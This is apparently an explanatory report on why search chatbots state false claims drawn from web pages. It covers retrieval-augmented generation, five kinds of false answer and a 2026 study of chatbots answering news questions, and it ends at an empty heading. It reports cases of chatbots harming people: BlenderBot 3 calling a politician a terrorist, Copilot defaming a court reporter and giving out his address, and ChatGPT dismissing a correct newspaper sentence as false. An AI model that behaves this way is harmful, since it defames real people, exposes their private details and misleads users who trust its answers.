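# Chatbots That State False Claims Drawn from Web Pages

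## How a chatbot turns web pages into an answer

A search chatbot is a chatbot that can search the web and use the results in its reply. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all do this for at least some questions. Search engines use much the same method to produce AI summaries, the machine-written answers that appear above the links on a results page. Some of the false statements these systems make come from the pages they retrieve, which may be wrong, outdated or about something else. A system can also misstate the content of an accurate page.

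### Why chatbots search

Every such system is built around a language model, a program that computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, given the text so far. It writes by adding a likely one, then computing again. Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it on a very large body of text, and those numbers come to encode much of what the text contained. This encoded information, called *model memory*, lets a model name the capital of France without looking it up.

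A model's memory stops at the date of its training text. Facebook AI's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021) gave the example of the American football player Tom Brady. Models of the time still placed him at the New England Patriots after he had won the 2021 Super Bowl with the Tampa Bay Buccaneers. A model's memory also contains little about obscure subjects. *Domain-specific Information Retrieval* (Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury, 2026), a survey of specialised search, notes that models invent facts most often on topics that rarely occur in their training text. Correcting either fault inside the model requires more training.

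Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, proposed a way round this. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search finds documents and the model writes its answer with them in view. Their system searched a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages. One component turned the question into a list of numbers and picked the passages whose own numbers matched it best; a language model then wrote the answer from the question and those passages. With x for the question, z for a passage and y for an answer, one version of the system computed

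p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the best-matching passages. An answer scores well if it is likely given passages that are themselves a good match for the question. No term in the formula stands for whether a passage is true. A second version took the sum afresh for each piece of a word, so that one sentence could draw on several passages.

"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" also reports a test of what happens when the index is out of date. The system was asked who held each of 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. It named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly when it used the 2018 Wikipedia, but only 4% when it used the 2016 Wikipedia. Replacing the index updated the system's answers without retraining, but a system that keeps an old index will give outdated answers.

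Models that searched the live web came a year later. Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021), in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, trained a model to write its own search engine queries, using some 9,600 conversations in which one of the two people could look things up. Human raters marked 5.3% of its responses as factually incorrect, compared with 7.1% for a comparable model without search. Facebook AI built this research into BlenderBot 2, which it released in July 2021 as the first chatbot able to generate internet search queries. Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, then split the work into three stages in a system they named SeeKeR. The same model wrote a query, copied the most relevant passage from the results, and composed a reply from that passage. Raters found errors in 3.94% of its turns and in about 4.2% of BlenderBot 2's, a difference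 that the project's page, ParlAI's *SeeKeR*, does not mark as significant. The design was used in BlenderBot 3 later that year.

Search has since become common in commercial products. Verberne and colleagues describe retrieval as built into ChatGPT and Copilot, and InfoQ (2025) reported in May on Anthropic's web search tool for developers who build on Claude.

### Six steps from question to answer

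Suppose a user asks who heads Tarnwick Foods, an invented company. Its chief executive, Ruth Adeyemi, took over from Paul Lindqvist in March 2026.

The system first decides whether to search. The developer documentation in Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists requests that trigger a search in Claude, including those about recent events, current prices, and facts about organisations or people that might have changed. Claude answers directly for mathematics, established facts and creative writing. According to an earlier version of the Gemini documentation, Google made this choice by having the model give each prompt a score between 0 and 1 and comparing the score with a threshold, 0.3 by default. A system that wrongly treats the answer to the Tarnwick question as an established fact will answer from the model's memory and probably name Lindqvist.

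The model next condenses the conversation into a short search query, and it can leave out something important. In one conversation that Komeili and colleagues published as a failure, the user had mentioned a venue called Elsewhere, but the model's query omitted it. Some systems skip the rewriting, such as the simplest of three modes that Microsoft offers developers, which sends the user's question straight to the search tool.

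The search engine then returns a ranked list of results. On an ordinary results page, each entry has a title, an address and a *snippet*, a short extract of the page. The results that reach Claude also carry the date the site was last updated, so Claude often has the information it needs to spot an old page. Rank matters a great deal because, according to Verberne and colleagues, most systems pass only the top five passages to the model. If all five concern Tarnwick's Canadian subsidiary, a sixth-ranked notice of Adeyemi's appointment won't affect the answer.

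In the fourth step, the system chooses which pages to open. OpenAI documents three separate actions for its reasoning models: running a search, opening a page, and looking for a phrase within a page. A model can therefore answer from the list of results without opening any of the pages. Developers can also restrict the tool to cached copies, so the model may read an old version of a page that its owner has since corrected. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude writes a short program that filters the results before they reach the model, which saves money but can also remove the sentence the model needed.

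These middle steps often repeat. Anthropic says a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and research that compares several subjects takes ten or more. A first query may bring up only Lindqvist, and a second that adds the current year may bring up the announcement.

The fifth step is composing the answer. The model receives the retrieved text together with the question and writes its answer by adding one likely piece of text after another. Model memory still influences the result. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) tested this on ATLAS, an earlier retrieval system, by putting a deliberately false answer, such as "Milan", into the text the model received. The model sometimes repeated the false answer and sometimes answered from memory with high confidence. Komeili and colleagues observed a related failure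 in which the model had the right text but produced a generic remark instead.

Last, the system attaches citations. In Google's format, each citation links a stretch of the answer, marked by its first and last character, to a web address. Google's example cites Al Jazeera for a sentence on Spain's victory in the 2024 European football championship, and UEFA, the sport's European governing body, for the next sentence, on Spain's record number of titles. Anthropic's citations include up to 150 characters of the cited text. OpenAI states that the links in the text show only the most relevant references and that the full list of pages consulted is often longer, so a reader who checks every link may still miss the page behind an error. Some citations are also attached to statements that the linked page contradicts.

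### Five kinds of false statement

The Tarnwick question can go wrong in five ways. The right answer in every row is Ruth Adeyemi.

| Kind of false statement | What the system retrieved | What it answered |
|---|---|---|
| *Repeated falsehood*: the statement matches the page, and the page is false | A business blog that wrongly names Owen Marsh as chief executive | Owen Marsh |
| *Wrong-source answer*: the statement matches a true page about a different event, place, group or scope | A correct page on Clara Voss, who heads the Canadian subsidiary | Clara Voss |
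| *Outdated answer*: the statement was once true and has since been overtaken | A 2023 profile of Paul Lindqvist, chief executive at the time | Paul Lindqvist |
| *Conflation*: the statement joins true pieces of information that do not belong together | A correct report that Adeyemi took over in March and Tom Hale stays on as finance director | Tom Hale, who took over in March |
| *Unsupported claim*: no retrieved page contains the statement | Pages on the company's products, with no mention of who runs it | Martin Cole |

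The early systems produced examples of several of these errors. SeeKeR's answer that the film director Wong Kar-wai was born in 1956 is a repeated falsehood. The film database IMDb gave that year, but Wikipedia has 1958, and Shuster and colleagues presume that IMDb was wrong. The model of Komeili and colleagues gave a wrong-source answer when it credited a research paper to the people who wrote a related one. SeeKeR also conflated two writers mentioned on a page that the search engine had found, naming Terry Teachout as the author of *The New Jim Crow*, which Michelle Alexander wrote.

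An outdated answer can come from an old page or from the model's memory, and it reads the same either way. Outdated answers also resemble wrong-source answers, since a profile from 2023 is in a sense a true page about a different time. The separate label is useful because comparing dates can reveal an outdated answer but can miss a wrong-source one, since a page like the one on Clara Voss may be current.

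### Faithful, true and "hallucinated"

An answer is faithful if the retrieved text supports it, and true if it matches the facts. An answer can be one without the other. "Owen Marsh" is faithful to the business blog but false. If the system retrieves only the product pages and the model supplies "Ruth Adeyemi" from memory, that answer is true but not faithful, because none of those pages supports it. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer.

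Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied the same split by having trained annotators compare one-sentence, machine-written summaries with 500 BBC news articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support, and over 90% of the material that came from outside the article was wrong. However, one model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 although the article gave no year. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the unsupported content in summaries was true. The share of unsupported content that is true probably depends on how much a model learned beforehand, since models with broad prior training had the highest proportion of true additions in the 2020 study. A statement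 that lacks support is worth checking, but it may still be true.

Researchers call many of these failures "hallucination", a term whose meaning has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. In research on summarisation, it came to mean anything the source did not support, even if it was true. Later it was extended to any fluent statement that is factually wrong. In their example, a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination under the summarisation definition, because the passage does not support it, even though it is factually correct.

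Recent work tends to keep both senses of "hallucination" and give each a name. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality hallucination, which contradicts the world, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the prompt or the supplied text. A summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the article reports its approval, is a faithfulness hallucination. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, uses the same two categories but counts a wrong answer as an error, not a hallucination, if the model expresses uncertainty.

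If "hallucination" means a claim that departs from the retrieved pages, the word fits conflations and unsupported claims. It does not fit a repeated falsehood or an outdated answer taken from an old page, because in both cases the model reproduced its source correctly. The wrong-source answer is disputable, since the name "Clara Voss" matches the page on Clara Voss, but *HalluScore* labels an answer that misinterprets the question as a faithfulness hallucination. If the word means any false claim, it covers all five answers but no longer shows whether the page, the search or the model was at fault.

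Liu and colleagues try to settle this by requiring whoever judges an answer to name a reference world, meaning the facts that count as true, and a rule for conflicts between sources. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those two choices. In their example of retrieval-augmented generation, the retrieved documents are correct in the reference world, and the conflict rule is that they override the model's memory. By that standard, "Owen Marsh" is the right answer when the business blog is the retrieved document.

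## A worked case: how BlenderBot 3 called a politician a terrorist

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in early August 2022 as a research demonstration. According to Meta AI (2022), users first had to acknowledge that the chatbot could make untrue or offensive statements. Later that month Jen King, who worked at Stanford University, asked it, "Who is a terrorist?" The chatbot said that this depended on whom one asked, then added, "According to some governments and two international organizations, Maria Renske Schaake is a terrorist." It then correctly described Schaake's political career.

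Schaake, King's colleague, is a Dutch politician who had spent ten years in the European Parliament and was by then international policy director at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. The New York Times' *What Can You Do When A.I. Lies About You?* (2023) reports that she could think of no group that would class her as a terrorist, although her work had made her unpopular in places such as Iran. She was also puzzled that the chatbot had used her full name, which she rarely uses because she goes by Marietje.

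Meta first sent the Daily Dot, which published *‘AI cannot be an excuse’*, a screenshot of a somewhat similar conversation in which BlenderBot 3 answered, "No, Marietje Schaake is not a terrorist." The chatbot wrongly added that she was a member of parliament in the Netherlands; she was a former member of the European Parliament. When the Daily Dot tried to recreate King's conversation, the chatbot declined to answer. In 2023 Meta told the New York Times that the model had combined two unrelated pieces of information into an incorrect sentence. That explanation does not identify the two pieces or where the model got them.

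The screenshot does little to explain King's result. The wording of the denial suggests that Meta's question named Schaake, which would normally lead the chatbot to search for her. King's question named nobody, so the chatbot had to supply a name. Meta may also have changed the chatbot between the two conversations. The New York Times reported that later updates seemed to fix the problem.

### Nine modules, one language model

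*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of nine modules. Eight use the same language model, and a control code in the model's input determines which job it does. The output of one module becomes part of the input to the next. The other module sends web searches to an outside search engine, Mojeek.

| Module | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Search decision | The latest message | "Do search" or "do not search" |
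| Search query | The conversation | A query |
| Internet search | The query | Documents or snippets from Mojeek |
| Knowledge response | The conversation and the retrieved documents | Text copied from a document, as a basis for the reply |
| Relevant entity | The conversation | A name or noun phrase, as a basis for the reply |
| New long-term memory | The latest message | A short note such as "I have a black cat", or nothing |
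| Memory access decision | The latest message and the stored notes | A decision on whether to use the notes |
| Memory access | The conversation and the stored notes | One note |
| Dialogue response | The conversation and whatever the other modules supplied | The reply that the user sees |

King's question probably triggered a search. Meta had trained the search decision partly on three large collections of factual questions, all labelled as needing a search, and "Who is a terrorist?" has the same form. The query module had learned from queries that people wrote during real conversations. It had little input here, so the query was probably close to the original question. A query like that can bring up pages on terrorism law, official lists of banned groups, and reports of debates about both. Such pages name many people who are not terrorists, including politicians.

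The knowledge response and the dialogue response then turn the results into a reply. The other modules matter less in this case. The entity module runs only when the system uses neither search nor stored notes, and it was trained to pick a phrase that already appears in the conversation. It could have picked "terrorist" from King's question alone, but not Schaake's name. The three memory modules keep notes on what came up earlier and retrieve them when they seem useful. They could have supplied Schaake's name only if it had come up before, or if the model had written a faulty note.

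Every message from the user and the chatbot also went through a separate classifier, a program that sorts messages into safe and unsafe, and a check against a list of sensitive keywords. If either found a problem, the chatbot changed the subject. Meta had trained the classifier on toxic comments and on conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, so it was suited to detecting abuse. A calm, grammatical sentence that falsely accused someone of terrorism could pass, and evidently one did.

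### Why copying did not keep the reply true

The knowledge response was the system's main protection against invented facts. In every training example, the correct output was copied directly from one of the documents. One source of examples, MS MARCO, is a collection of search questions with answers that people wrote in their own words, so Shuster and colleagues replaced each answer with the document sentence that overlapped with it most. They discarded the example if the overlap was too small, which left 281,658 of 808,731 examples, or about 35%.

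A copied phrase is certain to appear in a document, but the final reply can still attach it to the wrong thing. Some of the training data made this error more likely. Correct answers in the question-answering collections are often only a few words long, and the researchers used these as knowledge responses too. For a question that begins with "who", the module may therefore copy a name without the sentence that explains why it appears in the document.

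If Mojeek had returned a report of a debate on counter-terrorism policy that listed Schaake among the speakers, the module could have copied "Maria Renske Schaake" correctly. The dialogue module would then have received a question asking who is a terrorist and a name marked as the relevant knowledge. The obvious way to combine them is the sentence King saw, which called Schaake a terrorist.

The mix-up could also have happened in the other direction. "Some governments and two international organizations" sounds like a description of an armed group that appears on official terrorism lists. If the copied passage called the group only "it" or "the organisation", the dialogue module could have supplied Schaake's name as the missing subject, taking it from a different document or from model memory. Both reconstructions fit Meta's account of two unrelated pieces of information, and in both the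 model produces a false claim by combining two true ones.

The dialogue module had plenty of freedom to make the connection. It writes new text, and Meta trained it to be pleasant to talk to as well as informative. Its training data included conversations from a fantasy adventure game and a task of turning Wikipedia sentences into engaging remarks. None of the nine modules compares the finished reply with the text the knowledge module copied.

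Copying from a web page also copies the page's faults. Shuster and colleagues had people compare BlenderBot 3 with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that answered from memory, on questions about recent news. People judged BlenderBot 3 more up-to-date in 82% of comparisons and more specific in 76%, but more truthful in only 51%. According to the researchers, this was because BlenderBot 3 tended to copy from search results, some of which were old, incorrect or oddly formatted, while InstructGPT often replied that it had heard nothing about the topic.

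Raters marked 2.1% of turns by the largest version of BlenderBot 3 as factually incorrect, compared with 3.1% for its predecessor, BlenderBot 2. Meta AI advertised a 47% reduction at the launch, although those two figures work out to a reduction of about a third.

### The missing record

The error most likely arose in the knowledge response, the dialogue response, or both. If the system decided not to search, the name must have come from model memory or from something earlier in the conversation. Mojeek may also have returned a page that called Schaake a terrorist, in which case the reply repeated that page's false claim. That seems unlikely, because Schaake knew of no such accusation and Meta's statement suggests a different cause.

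Her full name is a small clue that the answer drew on a formal biography, as is the accurate summary of her career that followed. But biographies of politicians are common in both training text and search results, so the name could have come from either.

Users could click on any of BlenderBot 3's messages to see the search query, the document the system had selected, and the text it had copied from that document. If the text copied for the reply to King was only a name, both the copying step and the dialogue module would be at fault. If it was a full and accurate sentence about someone else, only the dialogue module would be at fault. The accounts of the case reproduce the conversation but not these details, so nobody outside Meta can say which step failed. The accounts also leave open which model replied, since Meta ran a small version with 3 billion parameters (internal numbers set during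 training) and a large one with 175 billion on the same website.

### Which step users blamed

In a companion study, people had already made this kind of diagnosis, reply by reply. For *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) paid workers in the United States to chat with BlenderBot 3's predecessors about practical tasks, such as choosing gravel for a driveway or finding a child-friendly resort in the Bahamas. Workers marked each reply as good or chose what would have improved it: a better search query, more attention to the relevant search results, or some other change to the response. If a reply needed improving, the worker supplied the correction and the conversation continued from there. The researchers released the data as FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search).

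The first batch of training data has 38,523 chatbot turns:

| Worker's verdict | Turns | Share of all turns | Share of faulty turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good response | 19,868 | 51.6% | |
| Query fault | 5,179 | 13.4% | 27.8% |
| Results-use fault | 6,875 | 17.8% | 36.9% |
| Response fault | 6,601 | 17.1% | 35.4% |

Nearly half of the replies were faulty, and the workers divided the faults fairly evenly among the three categories. Just under two thirds of the faults concerned the query or the use of the results, so perfecting the step that writes the final reply would still have left most of them in place. In the next batch of training data, 70,351 turns from models trained on the first batch, good responses rose to 55.9%, but the faults divided in similar proportions (28%, 37% and 35%).

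These are shares of unsatisfactory replies, which can be vague or off topic rather than false, so the share of false statements that began at each step could be quite different. Each faulty reply also received only one label, although a poor query and a careless reading can both contribute to the same mistake. "Response fault" was the leftover category for anything the other two did not cover.

More seriously, the labels do not reliably show where errors occur. The study included the original BlenderBot, which could not search the web at all, yet workers still blamed its search queries at a rate of 11.9% and its use of search results at 17.6%. Those labels can only mean that a search, or a particular search result, would have helped. Some of the labels given to the other models probably mean the same.

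They still helped repair the systems. Workers rated 49.3% of SeeKeR's replies as good before it was trained on corrections. Training on corrected replies raised this to 52.2%, and training on corrections to the individual steps raised it to 56.7%. BlenderBot 3 also learned from step-by-step corrections, and its largest version reached 64.8%. Its most common fault was still in using search results, at 11.6%, compared with 8.2% for the response and 7.5% for the query. Faults in using search results include selecting the wrong words from a page, which is one of the two most likely explanations for what happened to Schaake.

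The public website collected much less detail. A user who disliked a message could mark it as off-topic, "nonsensical / incorrect", rude, spam-like or "other". If King had used that menu, Meta would have learned that the reply was bad, but not which module had caused the error.

### Other people and a solar company

Some researchers call an identity that a chatbot has assembled from parts of several others a "Frankenperson". According to The New York Times, this can happen when there is little information about a person online. ChatGPT had credited Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, with several awards she never won. She told the newspaper that these systems can make connections nobody has written down, and that nothing restricts them to true ones. Chatbots can also confuse people who share a name. In 2023 an aerospace professor sued Microsoft, alleging that its Bing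 chatbot had merged his biography with that of a convicted terrorist with a similar name. Chatbots make comparable mistakes about people and organisations when they answer questions on the news.

Microsoft's Copilot probably accused Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, of crimes because his byline was on reports about them. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Copilot to see how it would present his articles. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) recounts that Copilot described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution, a convicted child abuser and a conman who preyed on widowers. Bernklau had covered trials at the district court in Tübingen for decades, and he thinks Copilot combined his name with the cases he had reported, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. A court report often has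 the journalist's name at the top and describes the defendant at length below, so a system that links the most prominent name to the crime will accuse the reporter. It is unknown whether Copilot made that link while reading his articles or learned it in training.

Copilot also gave out Bernklau's address and telephone number and, on request, directions to his home, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. He filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors declined it because no real person could count as the author of the statements. The accusations disappeared after the Bavarian data protection office contacted Microsoft, but Copilot was repeating them a few days later. No court appears to have ruled on his case since.

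The case of Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, is better documented because the company's complaint goes through the cited pages one by one. The account that follows is the plaintiff's. In September 2024 employees found that Google's AI summary described the company as facing a lawsuit from the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued it. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), the filing that contains the complaint, lists four pages that Google cited in support:

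- a Minnesota Star Tribune article about homeowners who faced large hidden fees for solar panels
- a customer review on Angie's List, a website where people rate tradespeople
- an announcement by the attorney general from April 2022, listing ten parties to a lawsuit
- a local news report on the same lawsuit, headlined "Minnesota AG Suing Four Solar Panel Sales Companies"

None of the four pages reports a lawsuit against Wolf River. The company says that the last two never mention it, but does not say this about the Star Tribune article or the review. The AI summary plausibly combined the company's name from one page with a real lawsuit against other firms in the same trade from another. Another AI summary that the company quotes supports this. It listed Wolf River among "solar lending companies" that the attorney general had sued, although Wolf River, unlike the companies in the real case,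 does not lend money.

Google's search suggestions may have encouraged the error. When people typed the company's name, Google suggested completions such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit". Anyone who clicked on one submitted a query based on the false premise that there was a lawsuit. The pages most relevant to such a query are about solar companies and lawsuits, whether or not they concern Wolf River.

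Wolf River blames the summaries for heavy losses, including a cancelled contract worth $150,000. It sued in March 2025, put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million in a letter, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google moved the case to federal court in June. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), from the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that this was too late, because Google had thirty days to act after learning how much money was at stake and took 87. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to Minnesota state court. That ruling, the latest reported step, concerned only which court should hear the case. The Volokh Conspiracy considers the claim considerably stronger than earlier ones of its kind, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can point to specific lost sales.

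Powless (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that the Canadian fiddler sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million and dropped the suit on July 29. MacIsaac alleged that an AI summary said he had been convicted of sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. If the convictions were someone else's, the summary confused two people, as in the other cases, but no court will now examine where it got the claims.

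### Who answers for the sentence

Schaake never sued Meta, and said she would not have known where to start. She was more concerned about people with less public standing, who would find it harder to prove that such a claim was false. At the time, Daniel Sereduick, a data protection lawyer, told the Daily Dot that someone should be answerable if a machine produces a statement that would be unlawful coming from a person. He thought this could be the operator, the publisher or both. He also expected intent to be harder to prove because it is difficult to see how a system reached its output.

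Courts have since begun to take up the question. In Bernklau's case, the lack of a human author ended the criminal complaint, but a civil suit can name the company that runs the system. A court in Munich has held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two local publishers to scams. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is contesting the decision. In the United States, Google failed in July 2026 to get a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That ruling allows the case to continue but does not establish that Google defamed him.

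In September another American judge allowed part of a suit by James Keene to proceed. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) sets out his allegations, which he has yet to prove. In May 2025 Google's AI summary stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and later that the sentence was for the murders of three women. Keene says in his complaint that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement about a life sentence. He also says that he told Google about the errors, and that its summaries still contained false claims about him in late September 2026.

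## Searching, and landing on the wrong page

In the Schaake case, nobody outside Meta could tell whether BlenderBot 3 had searched the web. The same doubt arises with newer chatbots.

### When a chatbot does not search

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, replied that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

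Wired called such answers expected behaviour, because the version of ChatGPT it used was trained on text ending in September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web this time and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that the system had made a different decision about whether to search. One retest cannot rule out other explanations, such as a fix OpenAI made for this topic after the raid. But the training text probably ended on the same date both times, so that date cannot be the whole explanation.

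Searching takes time and computing power, so companies let automatic routing systems decide when to search, and they do not disclose how these systems work. OpenAI tells users only that ChatGPT may search when a question would benefit from current information. Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the company's software had flagged Wired's question as "likely fraud", which, according to CJR, led it to use less computing power on the answer.

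Anthropic publishes part of Claude's system prompt, the text it places at the start of each conversation. But its *System prompts* gives only one version, which Claude uses in some chats with web search turned off. The programmer Simon Willison questioned Claude about its instructions and concluded that the web search guidelines are in a separate, unpublished part.

A few days after the raid, ChatGPT made a similar mistake about an older event. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the prize. ChatGPT replied that she hadn't, and that people often confuse it with the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize, which she shared in 2024. Earp then pasted in a sentence from The New York Times that mentioned her Nobel. ChatGPT called the sentence factually wrong and recommended a correction.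 *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2's training text ended in August 2025. The Nobel committee announced Machado's prize that October. ChatGPT therefore seems to have answered from memory, in which the Sakharov Prize was the closest match.

Without a search, a model cannot tell an event that happened after its training from one that somebody made up. Developers sometimes patch individual cases. Willison reports that Anthropic had included a passage in an earlier system prompt to stop Claude denying that Donald Trump was president, and dropped the passage once the model's training text reached January 2026. A patch like that covers only one fact, and the developer has to know about the problem before writing it.

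### How a query limits the answer

A model can distort search results by adding details to the query as well as by omitting them. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for nearby restaurants they would like. If ChatGPT has stored notes that the user is vegan and lives in San Francisco, it may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". If the user has since moved to Chicago, every result will be in the wrong city, even if the pages are accurate.

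Sometimes the question leaves out details needed for a good search query. In February 2026 Suzgun and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro how much the US had collected in tariff revenue the previous year, "according to the reported figures". They wanted the BBC's figure, $240 billion. Gemini found figures from $240 billion to $320 billion and chose the highest. One source for that figure combined customs and excise duties, and another gave an annualised rate, which projects the current pace over a full year. The question did not name the BBC or specify which duties to count, so even searching for its exact words would probably have brought up the same mixture of pages.

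### Two weeks of news questions

The tariff question was one of 2,100 in the study. From 9 to 22 February 2026 the researchers collected the top 15 articles each day from six BBC services: US and Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for these services in their own languages, so the articles are not translations from English. Gemini 3 Flash turned each day's articles into 25 questions per service, each with five possible answers. The questions were about details such as a figure, a place or the exact words of a quotation.

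The researchers put every question to six chatbots through the companies' developer interfaces, with web search available. Of the 12,600 answers, 88.1% were correct. On 6 April they ran a one-day comparison in which the chatbots answered the same questions with and without a list of options. The project's web page, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, gives the results for each model:

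| Chatbot | February, with options | 6 April, with options | 6 April, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 92.7% | 78–79% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 92.7% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 97% | 82–86% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 93.3% | 75–77% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 81.3% | 65–66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 69.3% | 45–47% |

Three language models graded the answers given without options, which is why some entries are ranges. Overall, accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to between 70% and 71% without them. Options can lead a model to the correct answer despite an error in its working. Asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia, GPT-5 divided about 357,000 licences by the province's 2019 population. It reported the result as 6.05 per 100 people, although the division gives 6.96, and then picked the nearest option, 6,240 per 100,000, which was correct. Without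 the options, it would presumably have given a wrong figure.

The graders of the free answers also marked a reply as wrong if it admitted to finding nothing, so those scores do not measure false statements alone. In Suzgun and colleagues' figures, Claude dropped from second place with answer options to fourth without them, although they state that the models kept the same ranking in both formats. Claude's lead with options was a single question.

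Switching search off shows how much accuracy a model can lose when it wrongly decides not to search. On the US and Canada questions, four of the models scored 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it. Grok 4 made fewer than one error a day with search and about 12 errors in 25 questions without it. Random guessing would score 20%, and many questions concerned new developments in stories the models already knew something about, which helps explain how they scored above 50% on events that happened after their training. If a model guessed at random whenever it didn't know, a score of 57% would mean it knew about 46% of the answers.

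### How the wrong answers arose

The researchers had three language models sort all 1,497 errors into eight categories:

| Category | Errors | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 581 | 38.8% | The search brought back too little relevant material, or none |
| Source divergence | 490 | 32.7% | The model used a relevant page that gave different details |
| Answer formatting | 137 | 9.2% | The model had the right information but gave its answer in a faulty form |
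| Inference override | 123 | 8.2% | The model's own reasoning or prior beliefs overrode the retrieved text |
| Entity misbinding | 67 | 4.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Reading comprehension | 49 | 3.3% | The model misread the right page |
| Temporal misalignment | 27 | 1.8% | The model confused dates or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 23 | 1.5% | The model lost a word such as "proposed" |

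Source divergence is close to what this report calls a wrong-source answer. The page often covers the right subject but with the wrong scope. In one case the model gave a figure for crude oil imports when the question was about all imports, and in another it counted only the men in a cricket competition. Such answers are hard to spot because the cited page supports them.

The researchers' main example comes from the Hindi questions. When asked what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian, GPT-5 answered 10% and cited the website sagarsandesh.in. BBC Hindi had reported 7%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a plain-language account by two of the researchers, describes the cited site as an English-language industry portal that carried the widely circulated figure of 10–12%. GPT-5 had reported this source faithfully, but the question was based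 on the BBC Hindi report.

Every chatbot was least accurate on Hindi questions, averaging 79.3% compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other five services. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this mainly to searches that return English pages instead of Hindi journalism. English Wikipedia was the most cited site in answers to Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet, although it accounted for only 3.1% of citations. The researchers could not tell whether the English pages came from the model's choice of query, the search engine's ranking, or a real shortage of Hindi pages. All their requests came from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English results than a user in India would get. BBC Hindi also runs more local and education stories, and the chatbots were less accurate on those topics in every language.

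The mariners example is weaker than it looks, because 7% may not be the right answer. BIMCO and ICS's *Seafarer Workforce Report* (2026), a count by two shipping associations, lists 140,718 Indian officers and 171,218 lower-ranked crew among 2,565,580 seafarers worldwide, or 12.2%. According to News On AIR's *India becomes world’s second-largest supplier of seafarers* (2026), the same series put India's share at 5.2% in 2015 and 6% in 2021. The new count came out after the February test, and it covers certified seafarers available for work, not only those at sea. GPT-5's 10% is still closer to it than the BBC's 7%, and "twelve percent" was one of the options. The question named no source or year. If it meant "according to BBC Hindi", GPT-5 answered from the wrong source, but its figure may have been more accurate than 7%.

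A question about floods in Morocco is a clearer example. BBC Arabic reported that the authorities had evacuated about 180,000 people from the city of Ksar el-Kebir. GPT-5 cited two pages that gave 50,000, probably an earlier count of the same evacuation. The answer options did not include 50,000, which was a sign that the pages did not match the question, but the model still chose one of the options, 10,000.

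### Questions with a false premise

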